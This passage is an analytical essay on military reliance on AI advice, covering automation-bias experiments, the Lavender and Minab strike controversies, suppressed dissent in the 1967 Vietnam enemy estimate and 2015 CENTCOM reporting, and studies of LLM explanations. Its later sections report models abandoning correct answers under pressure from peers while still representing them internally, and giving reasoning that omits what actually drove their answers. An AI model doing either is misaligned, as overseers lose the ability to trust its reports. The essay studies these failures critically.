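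Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The number of trials makes this doubtful. They say these figures cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The figures cover 516, so they seem to include nearly all of them. Many participants who "did not change" had probably already given the right answer. If so, the 45 percent figure is a poor measure of distrust, and its similarity in the two groups isn't very informative.

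The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, even though that adviser was wrong just as often as the other. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. That seems too reassuring, because the cadets were responding to a claim about quality that they couldn't check. An officer who reads a vendor's accuracy figure for a new model is in much the same position.

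The test also differs from staff work, since the participants were students and the task was recognizing aircraft shapes. Widespread use of chatbots began between the two surveys, so the public sample might do better or worse today. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, but an earlier review cited in the study found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines. Deployed software that is right 98 percent of the time could therefore make officers less watchful than this AI made the participants.

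The design couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants couldn't revise an answer when they received no advice. It also can't show whether West Point's teaching made cadets harder to sway or the academy attracts people who already are. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*).

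### The dispute over Lavender

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is partly about whether officers trusted it too much or followed orders to trust it. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 that the army knew Lavender was wrong about roughly 10 percent of the people it marked, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

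Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the results to the confidence level that commanders chose to accept. Their comment is a footnote in a study of something else, so it doesn't settle the matter. But if commanders accept one wrong name in ten and tell officers to approve the list quickly, the officers aren't necessarily biased. They may understand the error rate and apply a policy that tolerates it, in which case training them to be more sceptical would change little.

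Figures on how long reviews took and how many names reviewers rejected could help decide between the accounts, but none are public. The human check worked if reviewers rejected close to 10 percent of the names, mostly names listed in error, and failed if they rejected almost none, whatever the written rules required.

### What is known about the Minab school

In October 2026 Pentagon officials planned to hold back their report on the Minab school strike until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By 22 November the department had still not said what caused the strike, according to *The Atlantic*, as relayed by 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*. Most of the public information about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously, chiefly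 to Bloomberg.

The outdated target record is the best-supported part of the account, because commercial satellite images show the changes to the site independently of what officials say. By 2017 the images showed walls between the school and the military compound, with separate entrances, and by 2018 they showed a football pitch and playground markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Anyone who compared recent images with the target file could have seen a problem, even without the analyst's lost 2019 note.

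The role of AI is less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). If so, they made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the file was sound. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Both statements can be true, since the staff may have counted on a check that the software was never meant to perform.

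No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or that an AI chose the school. The Decoder relays reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but nobody has shown that the school was one of them. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who worked from old information. Semafor adds that reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

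AI could still have contributed by changing how people worked. According to the officials, Maven helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and the order for a massive opening assault left less time for checks. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams, and none of their members reviewed the site. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps (Egypt Independent). Any one of several checks might have saved the school, so looking for a single cause makes little sense. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*), but that legal finding doesn't establish how much the staff relied on AI.

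After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Whether such tools make strikes safer depends on what the staff stops doing. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target files are outdated and that human reviewers catch half of them:

| | Outdated files that get through |
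|---|---|
| Human review alone | 10 |
| Human review and software that independently catches 80% | 2 |
| Software that catches 80%, no human review | 4 |
| Software that catches 30%, no human review | 14 |
| Software that doesn't check for outdated files, no human review | 20 |

The last row shows what could happen if a whole staff assumed that the software made a check it didn't. If the officials' account is right, some of the staff at Central Command made that assumption. No one seems to have published how many outdated files the new tools catch, so an officer who sees no warning from them can't tell whether dropping the human review would let through 4 bad files or 14.

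## How dissenting estimates disappear

An officer who spots an error still has to get the correction into the assessment the commander reads. In 1967, many CIA analysts and several officers on the American command's own staff in Saigon believed the official count of enemy forces in South Vietnam was far too low. Yet the intelligence agencies' joint estimate that November gave an even lower count than the previous year's.

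### The count of enemy forces in 1967

Samuel Adams, a young CIA analyst, began working on the war in 1965 by studying the Viet Cong's morale. Sinclair (2006), who had once worked at the desk next to his, writes in *A Review of Who the Hell Are We Fighting?* that so many of them were deserting that, once Adams added the body counts, it was hard to see how they could go on fighting. Adams then read further into captured documents and concluded that there were two or three times as many Viet Cong as the official count showed. The desertions now looked less damaging, since a force of 300,000 that loses 100,000 people a year is in serious trouble, but a force of 600,000 might replace them. By December 1966 Adams put total enemy strength at 600,000.

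The command, under General William Westmoreland, put enemy strength at just under 300,000. Its figure for guerrillas and village militia, 112,760, had not changed for more than a year and a half. In May 1967 the CIA told the State Department that the true total was probably around 500,000.

Some of Westmoreland's officers agreed. That month his intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, forwarded a study with much higher figures for guerrillas and militia. The historian Edwin Moïse lists the study among the documents from a later lawsuit. A staff member recalled that Westmoreland responded to a higher estimate by asking what he would tell the president, Congress and the press. McChristian soon left his post. In July Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the count, told the CIA's George Allen that he personally believed the figure of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000 because that limit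 was "a command position".

Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted to settle the dispute in a special national intelligence estimate, which gives the president the agencies' joint judgment. In August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that including the militia would raise the total to at least 420,000. The command had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. Abrams proposed leaving the militia out because he expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion".

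Helms sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon with a delegation that included Adams. On 10 September Carver cabled that the command was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and that Westmoreland had given what amounted to an order not to exceed a 300,000 ceiling. Four days later Carver had agreed to a compromise. The figures below come from the CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), which the agency prepared after Adams had made his accusations public:

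| | Washington's draft, August | Command | Agreed in Saigon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 |
| Support troops | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Political cadre | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Irregulars (mainly village militia) | 120,000 | no figure | no figure |
| Total | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 299,000–334,000 |

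Most of the change came from dropping the irregulars, which took 120,000 off each end of Washington's range. In all, the low end fell by 132,000 and the high end by 157,000. For the military forces still counted, the agreed range of 224,000 to 249,000 was above the command's figure and within Washington's own range. The CIA could therefore deny that its delegation had accepted the military's numbers, even though the low end of the new total was only 1,000 above the command's total.

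It isn't clear why Carver gave way. Adams claimed that a cable from Helms had left the delegation no choice, but the CIA denied in its statement that the cable existed. Helms later said that the agencies had to agree on some figure and that it didn't matter which.

The conclusions of the November estimate left out the support troops as well, so the remaining figures added up to at most 208,000. The previous year's estimate had given 285,000 to 305,000. Comparing the two showed an apparent drop of nearly 100,000 in enemy strength, although the agencies had also changed what they were counting. The text explained the change and mentioned that the self-defense militia alone might have numbered about 150,000 in early 1966. But Harold Ford, who wrote the CIA's history of the dispute, thought that such caveats, deep in the document, could not offset the numbers at the beginning.

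### The case for leaving people out

The command had reasonable grounds for excluding the irregulars. It was compiling an order of battle, a list of enemy units with strict evidence requirements for each entry, such as a prisoner or several official documents from the unit's headquarters. The CIA accepted in its statement that such a list always lags behind events and gives a lower count than an estimate would. Many irregulars were also part-time and hard to count, and a total that adds village militiamen to full-time soldiers is a poor measure of fighting power.

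These are good arguments for listing the militia separately, but weaker ones for giving no estimate, because a wide range would have conveyed the uncertainty better. Carver also had evidence that the Viet Cong often gave irregulars combat tasks. In addition, the command was watching for the crossover point in enemy losses. If American units included dead militiamen in the body count but the strength figures excluded them, the enemy would have looked closer to collapse than it was.

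The command's internal messages also suggest that the military argument wasn't the main one, since Abrams's cable was about the press. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the 300,000 figure in Saigon, admitted to Allen years later that "of course" he hadn't believed it. When Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS over a documentary about the affair, McChristian and Hawkins both testified that the limit was political.

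Adams's own numbers are disputed. War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* (2015) reports that the political scientist James Wirtz thinks the forces in the Tet Offensive of January 1968 were too small to fit the CIA's figures. The article adds that local Viet Cong officials may have inflated the documents Adams used, to convince their superiors that they were meeting recruitment targets. In that case, Adams had partly replaced the command's distorted reporting with the Viet Cong's. Moïse finds the suggestion that the command's figures for combat forces were too high preposterous, and he thinks the evidence of deliberate distortion is convincing. But he also thinks the president seems to have known much of what the command's reports left out.

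That last point limits what we can conclude from the episode. The CIA lists eight papers from 1966 to 1968 that gave senior officials higher figures or expressed doubts about the official ones. The dissent was missing mainly from the document meant to settle the question, so that document probably misled only those who had no other source. Helms told Adams that even a million more Viet Cong would not have changed American policy. If he was right, an honest total would have made less difference than Adams hoped.

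### Cover notes and careers

Officials can also remove or discount dissent when they pass an estimate on. In September 1967 Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only the positive developments in the war. Helms sent one with a note saying it wasn't a true picture, and according to Allen, Rostow removed the note before giving the list to the president. In December CIA analysts in Saigon predicted a nationwide offensive that would probably determine the war's direction. Carver told the White House not to treat this as the agency's considered view, and the Tet Offensive began about six weeks later.

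Dissent also put careers at risk. In Sinclair's account, Adams's superiors went from calling him outstanding to pressing him to resign in about three years. Hawkins was unwilling to risk his own career by challenging his superiors. Allen thought about resigning, but he had four daughters and knew no other work. Both men agreed with Adams at the time but testified for him only after they had retired. A president who counted open dissenters in 1968 would have greatly underestimated how many people disagreed.

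### The Central Command complaints

In June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, and the United States soon began air strikes in support of Iraqi forces. In May 2015 an intelligence analyst at Central Command complained that his superiors were imposing a false account in which the Iraqis fought well and the Islamic State struggled. Two official investigations reached rather different conclusions.

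A House Joint Task Force (2016) found that the command's intelligence reports were consistently more optimistic than the judgments of many of its senior analysts. In the four campaigns the task force examined, the reports were also more optimistic than other agencies' assessments. A reorganization had removed from the daily reports some of the analysts who knew most about the Islamic State and who often disagreed with the leadership. For a time, only senior officials could exchange comments on drafts with other agencies. Leaders also cited reports from troops in the field to justify changing an analyst's text, and no witness could name a case where this had made the text more pessimistic. The task force spoke to only 11 people and didn't receive all the documents it requested. House Democrats published separate findings (The Washington Times, 2016).

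The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) drew on 120 witnesses and millions of emails and files. It found no falsification and no intentional or systematic distortion. The investigators also randomly sampled 140 reports and compared the first and final versions of the 137 for which they had both. Thirty edits made the Islamic State look weaker and 15 made it look stronger, while edits about Iraqi forces split almost evenly.

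The investigators concluded that the split of 30 to 15 could be due to chance. But if each edit were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time. Edits to the same report probably aren't independent, because one reviewer may make several, so the true figure should be higher. The overall tone of the reports also moved the other way, with nine becoming more favourable to the Islamic State and five less. The sample is weak evidence for either side.

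Comparing drafts with final reports can't reveal dissent that analysts left out of their drafts. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that some analysts censored themselves and didn't submit assessments they thought would conflict with their leaders' account. Half of the 137 reports had no substantive changes, which could mean either that leaders accepted the analysts' views or that analysts had already written to suit their leaders. In a 2015 survey, about 40 percent of the analysts and managers who responded reported an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence.

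Much of the remaining disagreement is about intent. The command's later intelligence director told Congress that it had problems with communication, leadership and training, not integrity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But reporting can be biased without anyone intending it. The inspector general found that the intelligence chief at the time liked high-confidence reports, and that his staff sometimes left out intelligence that operators hadn't confirmed instead of including it with a caveat. Suppose ten accurate reports of Iraqi successes and ten of Iraqi failures arrive, and operators working with the Iraqis confirm nine of the successes but only five of the failures. A summary of the confirmed reports would contain only true statements, but nearly twice as much good news as bad.

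### What remains when software drafts the estimate

Redefinition carries over easily to an AI staff system. If a database has fields for soldiers, support troops and guerrillas but none for militia, every total drawn from it will omit the militia, even if nobody orders an analyst to leave them out. Whoever would have chosen the commander's briefers can instead choose the system's settings, such as which sources it reads and whether its instructions call for caveats. An administrator can remove a caveat from every briefing at once, but software can also keep a record of each version. Such a record would have made Rostow's removal of the note easy to discover.

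An AI staff system that gives a single answer can hide dissent just as a single agreed estimate does. In 1967 the agencies took months to settle on one estimate, and the argument left angry people who remembered the alternatives. A model can merge conflicting reports in seconds, without such an argument. Suppose a commander asks where the enemy's main force is, when it will attack and whether it has tanks. Based on the evidence, one answer to each question has a 60 percent probability and another has 40 percent, and the three questions are independent. A briefing that gives only the likelier answer to each question covers one of eight possible combinations and has a 22 percent chance (0.6³) of being entirely right.

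A ranked list can have a similar effect. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that AI tools often determine which options reach a commander. He distinguishes this from automation bias because the other options never appear on the screen. If a system's top three plans include the best one 80 percent of the time, a commander who sees only those three will miss it the other 20 percent of the time, even if he has perfect judgment and no faith in the software. The three plans may also be nearly identical. If the software sorts by a single score, three crossings of the same river an hour apart could all rank above a plan to go around it.

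Human staffs discard options too, but a commander who gets three courses of action from his planners can ask what they rejected and why. He could get a better answer from software than from tired planners if the software kept its full ranking and he could open it. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. Another sensor suggested that he had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognized his walk. The analyst could recover the lost footage because the system had only moved it down its list. One participant's anecdote can't show how common such losses are, and nobody seems to have measured how often a ranking hides the option a commander would have chosen.

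### Whether model agents converge on the majority view

A developer might try to bring disagreement back by having several model agents discuss a question. The benefit depends on their independence. If five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right 84 percent of the time, and a unanimous answer will be right almost 99 percent of the time. If four of them simply copy the first, the answer will always be unanimous and will be right only 70 percent of the time. (Agents built on related models may make the same errors even without seeing each other's answers.)

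Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested how readily agents give in to peers who agree on a wrong answer. They asked four open-weight models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly on its own. Three scripted "peers" then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The four models switched to the peers' answer in 8, 25, 39 and 90 percent of cases, respectively.

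Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activations as they answered. Three of the four models still represented the right country, Spain, after switching to the wrong capital, though nobody had named Spain. The trace was strong in one model and modest in the other two. Ni and Zou interpret it as a premise the model still represents, which is less than a belief, so the parallel with Colonel Graham's private doubts is loose. But the finding does mean that a count of agreeing agents can overstate how much the discussion changed the models' internal representations.

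In one variation, one model went from giving in 8 percent of the time to 89 percent when its own earlier answer was hidden from it. So a staff that wants several agents' views should probably have each agent answer before it sees the others' answers, keep those answers visible to the agents, and show them to the commander.

Adding a single dissenter to a group of language models may not help much. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, about 32 percent of people's answers followed a group that was obviously wrong, and one ally who gave the right answer cut this to about 5.5 percent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports a similar test with 12 open-weight models and seven scripted peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the peers were unlabelled and 16.7 percent when the peers shared a group label with the model. A correct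 ally from the same group left the 16.7 percent rate almost unchanged, while one from a different group raised it to 21.4 percent. Some labels named the model's family, and others were arbitrary, such as "Group Blue".

If a headquarters adds a dissenting model from another company, that model's correct answer could therefore strengthen the majority's wrong one. Still, the models tested resisted the majority most of the time. When Soffer and colleagues told them to reason before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7 percent and most of the effects of group labels disappeared.

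Both experiments used questions with known answers. *CONCAT* (2026), a paper on teams of LLM agents, points out that most conformity tests present either a unanimous group or controlled opposition, while agents in practice see a mix of answers. It also cites evidence that models conform less when they are confident in their first answer. Questions about an enemy's intentions seldom allow much confidence, so conformity could be higher in staff work than in these tests.

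### Objections on request

The best argument for AI here is that a model has no career to lose. An officer can ask it at any hour for the ten strongest objections to the general's plan, and it will write them. Hawkins and Allen had the objections in 1967 but decided that pressing them was too risky.

A human objection is informative partly because people don't always object. Suppose 30 percent of plans have a serious flaw. An officer who risks something by speaking up might object to 40 percent of the flawed plans and 5 percent of the sound ones. If he objects, the chance that the plan is flawed rises to 77 percent. A model asked for objections might produce a convincing set for 95 percent of flawed plans and 90 percent of sound ones. Its objections would raise the chance only to 31 percent, so the commander learns almost nothing from the mere fact that the model objected. The drawback of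 relying on the officer is that he says nothing about most of the flawed plans.

Only the content of a requested objection is therefore informative. "The enemy may react faster than expected" applies to any plan. "The plan relies on the northern bridge, and Tuesday's patrol reported doubts that it will hold a tank" gives the staff a source and a specific claim to check. Suppose a model writes ten objections to each of 100 plans and identifies the real flaw in 60 percent of the 30 flawed ones. Only 18 of its 1,000 objections would point to a real flaw. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or about nine hours per flaw found. That time is worth spending if the flaw would have wrecked an operation, but a staff can't spare it the night before an attack.

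Whether the model can find the flaw also depends on which documents it is given. Adams disagreed because he had gone through captured documents that the command had largely left out of its count. A model given only the November estimate's headline figures could have produced a general warning about uncertainty, but it couldn't have calculated how many militiamen the estimate left out. Given the captured documents, it might have taken only an afternoon to process much of what Adams read, but its count would also have repeated any exaggeration in them.

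An army could test AI objections by planting known faults in half of a set of exercise plans. It could then count how often the model names the fault, and how many specific but false objections it raises against the sound plans. The conformity experiments come closest to this, but their dissenters were scripted, so they can't show whether a model asked to object would find anything. Even a good result wouldn't entirely remove the risk to an officer's career, because he still has to bring the objection to the general. He may find this easier if he can say the software raised it. But a chief of staff who tires of objections can delete the instruction that asks for them, which is much easier than getting rid of an analyst like Adams.

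## How written explanations affect reliance compared with bare numbers

A planner in Saigon could not tell from a hamlet's C rating why it wasn't a B. An LLM given the same month's reports could write that security had worsened because guerrillas crossed the river after a sweep in March, and that two ambushes and a school closing were part of the same campaign. If the planner then asked about something else, such as a ferry, the model would answer that too, probably in the same assured tone.

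The written explanation contains claims that the grade did not. The reports may show only that the ambushes and the school closure happened in the same month, and the school may have closed because the teacher was ill. A planner who sees only a C at least knows that he has no explanation, but one who believes the written explanation may send aircraft across the river.

Current models readily make unsupported causal claims when asked for advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, six business cases in which two things were correlated but the evidence couldn't show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models kept to that limit in 92 to 100 percent of responses, depending on the model. When asked for practical advice, they did so in only 7 to 18 percent. Asking them to reconsider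 their judgment from the perspective of causal relationships raised the rate to between 71 and 100 percent. All six cases were about companies adopting AI, so the exact rates may not apply to a headquarters. But a commander's questions are nearly always practical, and a staff could add the request to reconsider with almost no effort.

### The decision to check

A commander who receives an assessment can act on it or have somebody check it first. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, outweighs the time and effort of the check. He doesn't know the true chance, so he has to use his own estimate. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more general theory of this kind, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, often unconsciously.

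Suppose an undetected error costs 10, a check normally costs 1 and always finds the error, and the AI is actually wrong 20 percent of the time:

| What the commander gets | Error rate he believes | Cost of a check | Loss he expects without one | Does he check? | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | 20% | 1 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Fluent account | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | No | 2 |
| Fluent account with links to the reports | 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.3 |

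The fluent account doubles the commander's average loss, although it is exactly as accurate as the score. He skips the check because he believes the AI is wrong only 5 percent of the time, and skipping would be right if that were true. The links help him without changing this belief, because they make checking easy enough to be worthwhile even at a 5 percent error rate.

An explanation could help even more by making wrong assessments look more doubtful than right ones. If 20 of 100 assessments are wrong, and each check counts as a loss of 1 and each missed error as a loss of 10, then checking them all loses 100 and checking none loses 200. If the explanations led the commander to doubt 15 of the wrong assessments and only 5 of the right ones, he could check just those 20. He would lose 20 on the checks and 50 on the five errors he missed, or 70 in total. Explanations that made every assessment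 equally convincing would not help him choose which ones to check.

### Explanations that are quick to check

Designers of AI tools long hoped that people would reject bad advice if they saw the bad reasoning behind it. Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a sentence or two of argument for the LSAT questions.

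The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence figure and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation of its answer. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, these explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognize those mistakes on their own.

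In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest that people rarely think through each explanation and instead develop general rules about when to follow the AI. A rule such as "it gave reasons, so it's probably right" would raise trust in both good and bad advice.

But people use explanations that save them enough work. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people accepted wrong exits just as often with the highlighting as without it. In mazes of 50 by 50, they accepted fewer wrong exits with the highlighting, because tracing a line was much easier than solving the maze. In further studies, people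 also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation took less effort to check and when a correct answer earned more money, which is consistent with the calculation above.

The walls made this a favourable test, because anyone who traced a wrong path would find the error. A fuel estimate for a road march is fairly similar, since an officer can redo the arithmetic in a few minutes. An officer can't check an account of why the enemy will attack on Thursday in the same way. CSET makes a related distinction between predictions based on physical laws and predictions about human interactions, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data.

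### Length and confident wording

If a commander can't check an account, his belief about its accuracy has to come largely from the prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read LLM explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer, which the readers couldn't see.

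One way to score such estimates is to measure how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal figures scored 75 to 78 percent, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60 percent. Much of the information about likely mistakes therefore didn't reach the readers.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and how likely it was to be correct. Readers became more confident as the text got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54 percent with long explanations, 57 percent with the briefest). Extra detail in a staff assessment should often make the reader less confident that all of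 it is correct. If a paragraph contains five independent claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59 percent.

Wording also had a strong effect. People trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. To simulate a model whose wording matched its internal confidence figures, the researchers kept only the responses where the two agreed. Readers' estimates were then more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. A summary that drops "probably", as the clinical summaries often did, removes a cue that readers evidently know how to use.

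However, better estimates didn't improve the readers' own answers. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. An officer who doubts a claim about a bridge can send an engineer to look at it, so well-matched wording might help him more than it helped the readers. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and the gap could be larger or smaller with current models.

### Reasons compared with sources

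Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of clickable sources. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers tended to look plausible:

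| People who agreed with the AI | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| When it was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. When people saw an explanation along with the sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

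Whether the explanations did harm overall depends on how often the AI is right. Explanations without sources raised agreement with the AI by 11 points when it was right and 4.6 points when it was wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, these figures imply that explanations improve decisions whenever the AI is right more than about 30 percent of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the AI has to be right more than about 81 percent of the time. The case against explanations is therefore weaker for a very accurate model, unless accepting a wrong answer would be catastrophic.

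Explanations made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions, even though being able to ask them is an obvious advantage of an LLM over a letter grade. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants were likely to ask a follow-up question 65 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it included an explanation. They also seldom opened the sources, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. The links were real and mostly accurate, and invented or irrelevant ones would presumably have helped less.

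A written explanation can reveal an error by contradicting itself, which a letter grade can't do. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which simple arithmetic shows is about half. People still accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions weren't assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

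### One-sided and two-sided arguments

Newer experiments have produced mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

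The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with a prediction alone, and much of the increase came on trials where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, and it slowed people down. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent).

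An explanation could also present the case against the AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of the participants to solve. They also tested reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before giving an answer. Each group had 25 people, and half of the AI's answers were wrong:

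| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The one-sided argument did increase acceptance of wrong answers, but the trace didn't, and people who saw the trace were right as often overall as those who saw both sides (60.4 percent in each group). With two-sided arguments, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54 to 47 percent, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the drop could easily be due to chance. A headquarters could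 reasonably try briefings that argue both sides, but this experiment is weak evidence that they work.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

In the same experiment, participants said in 83 percent of cases that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57 percent for the reasoning trace. But a second model had written those arguments after seeing the first model's answer, so the text that participants found most helpful was not based on how the first model had reached that answer.

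An explanation can give reasons to think an answer is true, or it can describe what led the model to give it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. One test is to change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the explanation includes it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options. These changes could alter the models' answers without a corresponding change in the stated reasons.

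A staff could run the same test on a system that recommends one of three plans. If the system picks whichever plan is listed first and always justifies the choice by the terrain, the order is influencing the recommendation and the explanation leaves this out.

Reasoning models, which write a trace before they answer, seem more faithful than other models, but they still leave out a great deal. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families, so a result for one model is a poor guide to its replacement. The companies behind the leading models also tend to show users only a summary of the trace, according to Palod and colleagues, and the summary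 can omit still more.

The difficulty of the task also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. On other questions, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model that works out the fuel for a march in several stages may depend on the written steps, but when choosing between two river crossings, it might make the same recommendation without them.

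Researchers can test whether the written reasoning determined a recommendation by inserting an error into the reasoning. If they change "the northern bridge is sound" to "the northern bridge is unsound" and the recommendation stays the same, the condition of the bridge probably didn't determine it.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a briefing mentions that a bridge sagged and the patrol log confirms it, the commander has learned something, whatever caused the model to include it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that the danger is misplaced trust, because plausible steps can convince people that the model reached its answer soundly. An officer who finds the reasons sensible may trust the next recommendation more than he should.

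People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, as Westmoreland's command seems to have done when it left the militia out of its count in 1967. Software is easier to examine for this, because a staff can rerun it with the plans in a different order.

### When text is better than a score

The strongest argument for written explanations is that readers can check them more easily than a bare grade. No one could tell from a hamlet's C alone whether it was correct. When a written assessment cites its reports, an officer can open the patrol log, ask which report the conclusion depends on and notice when two paragraphs disagree.

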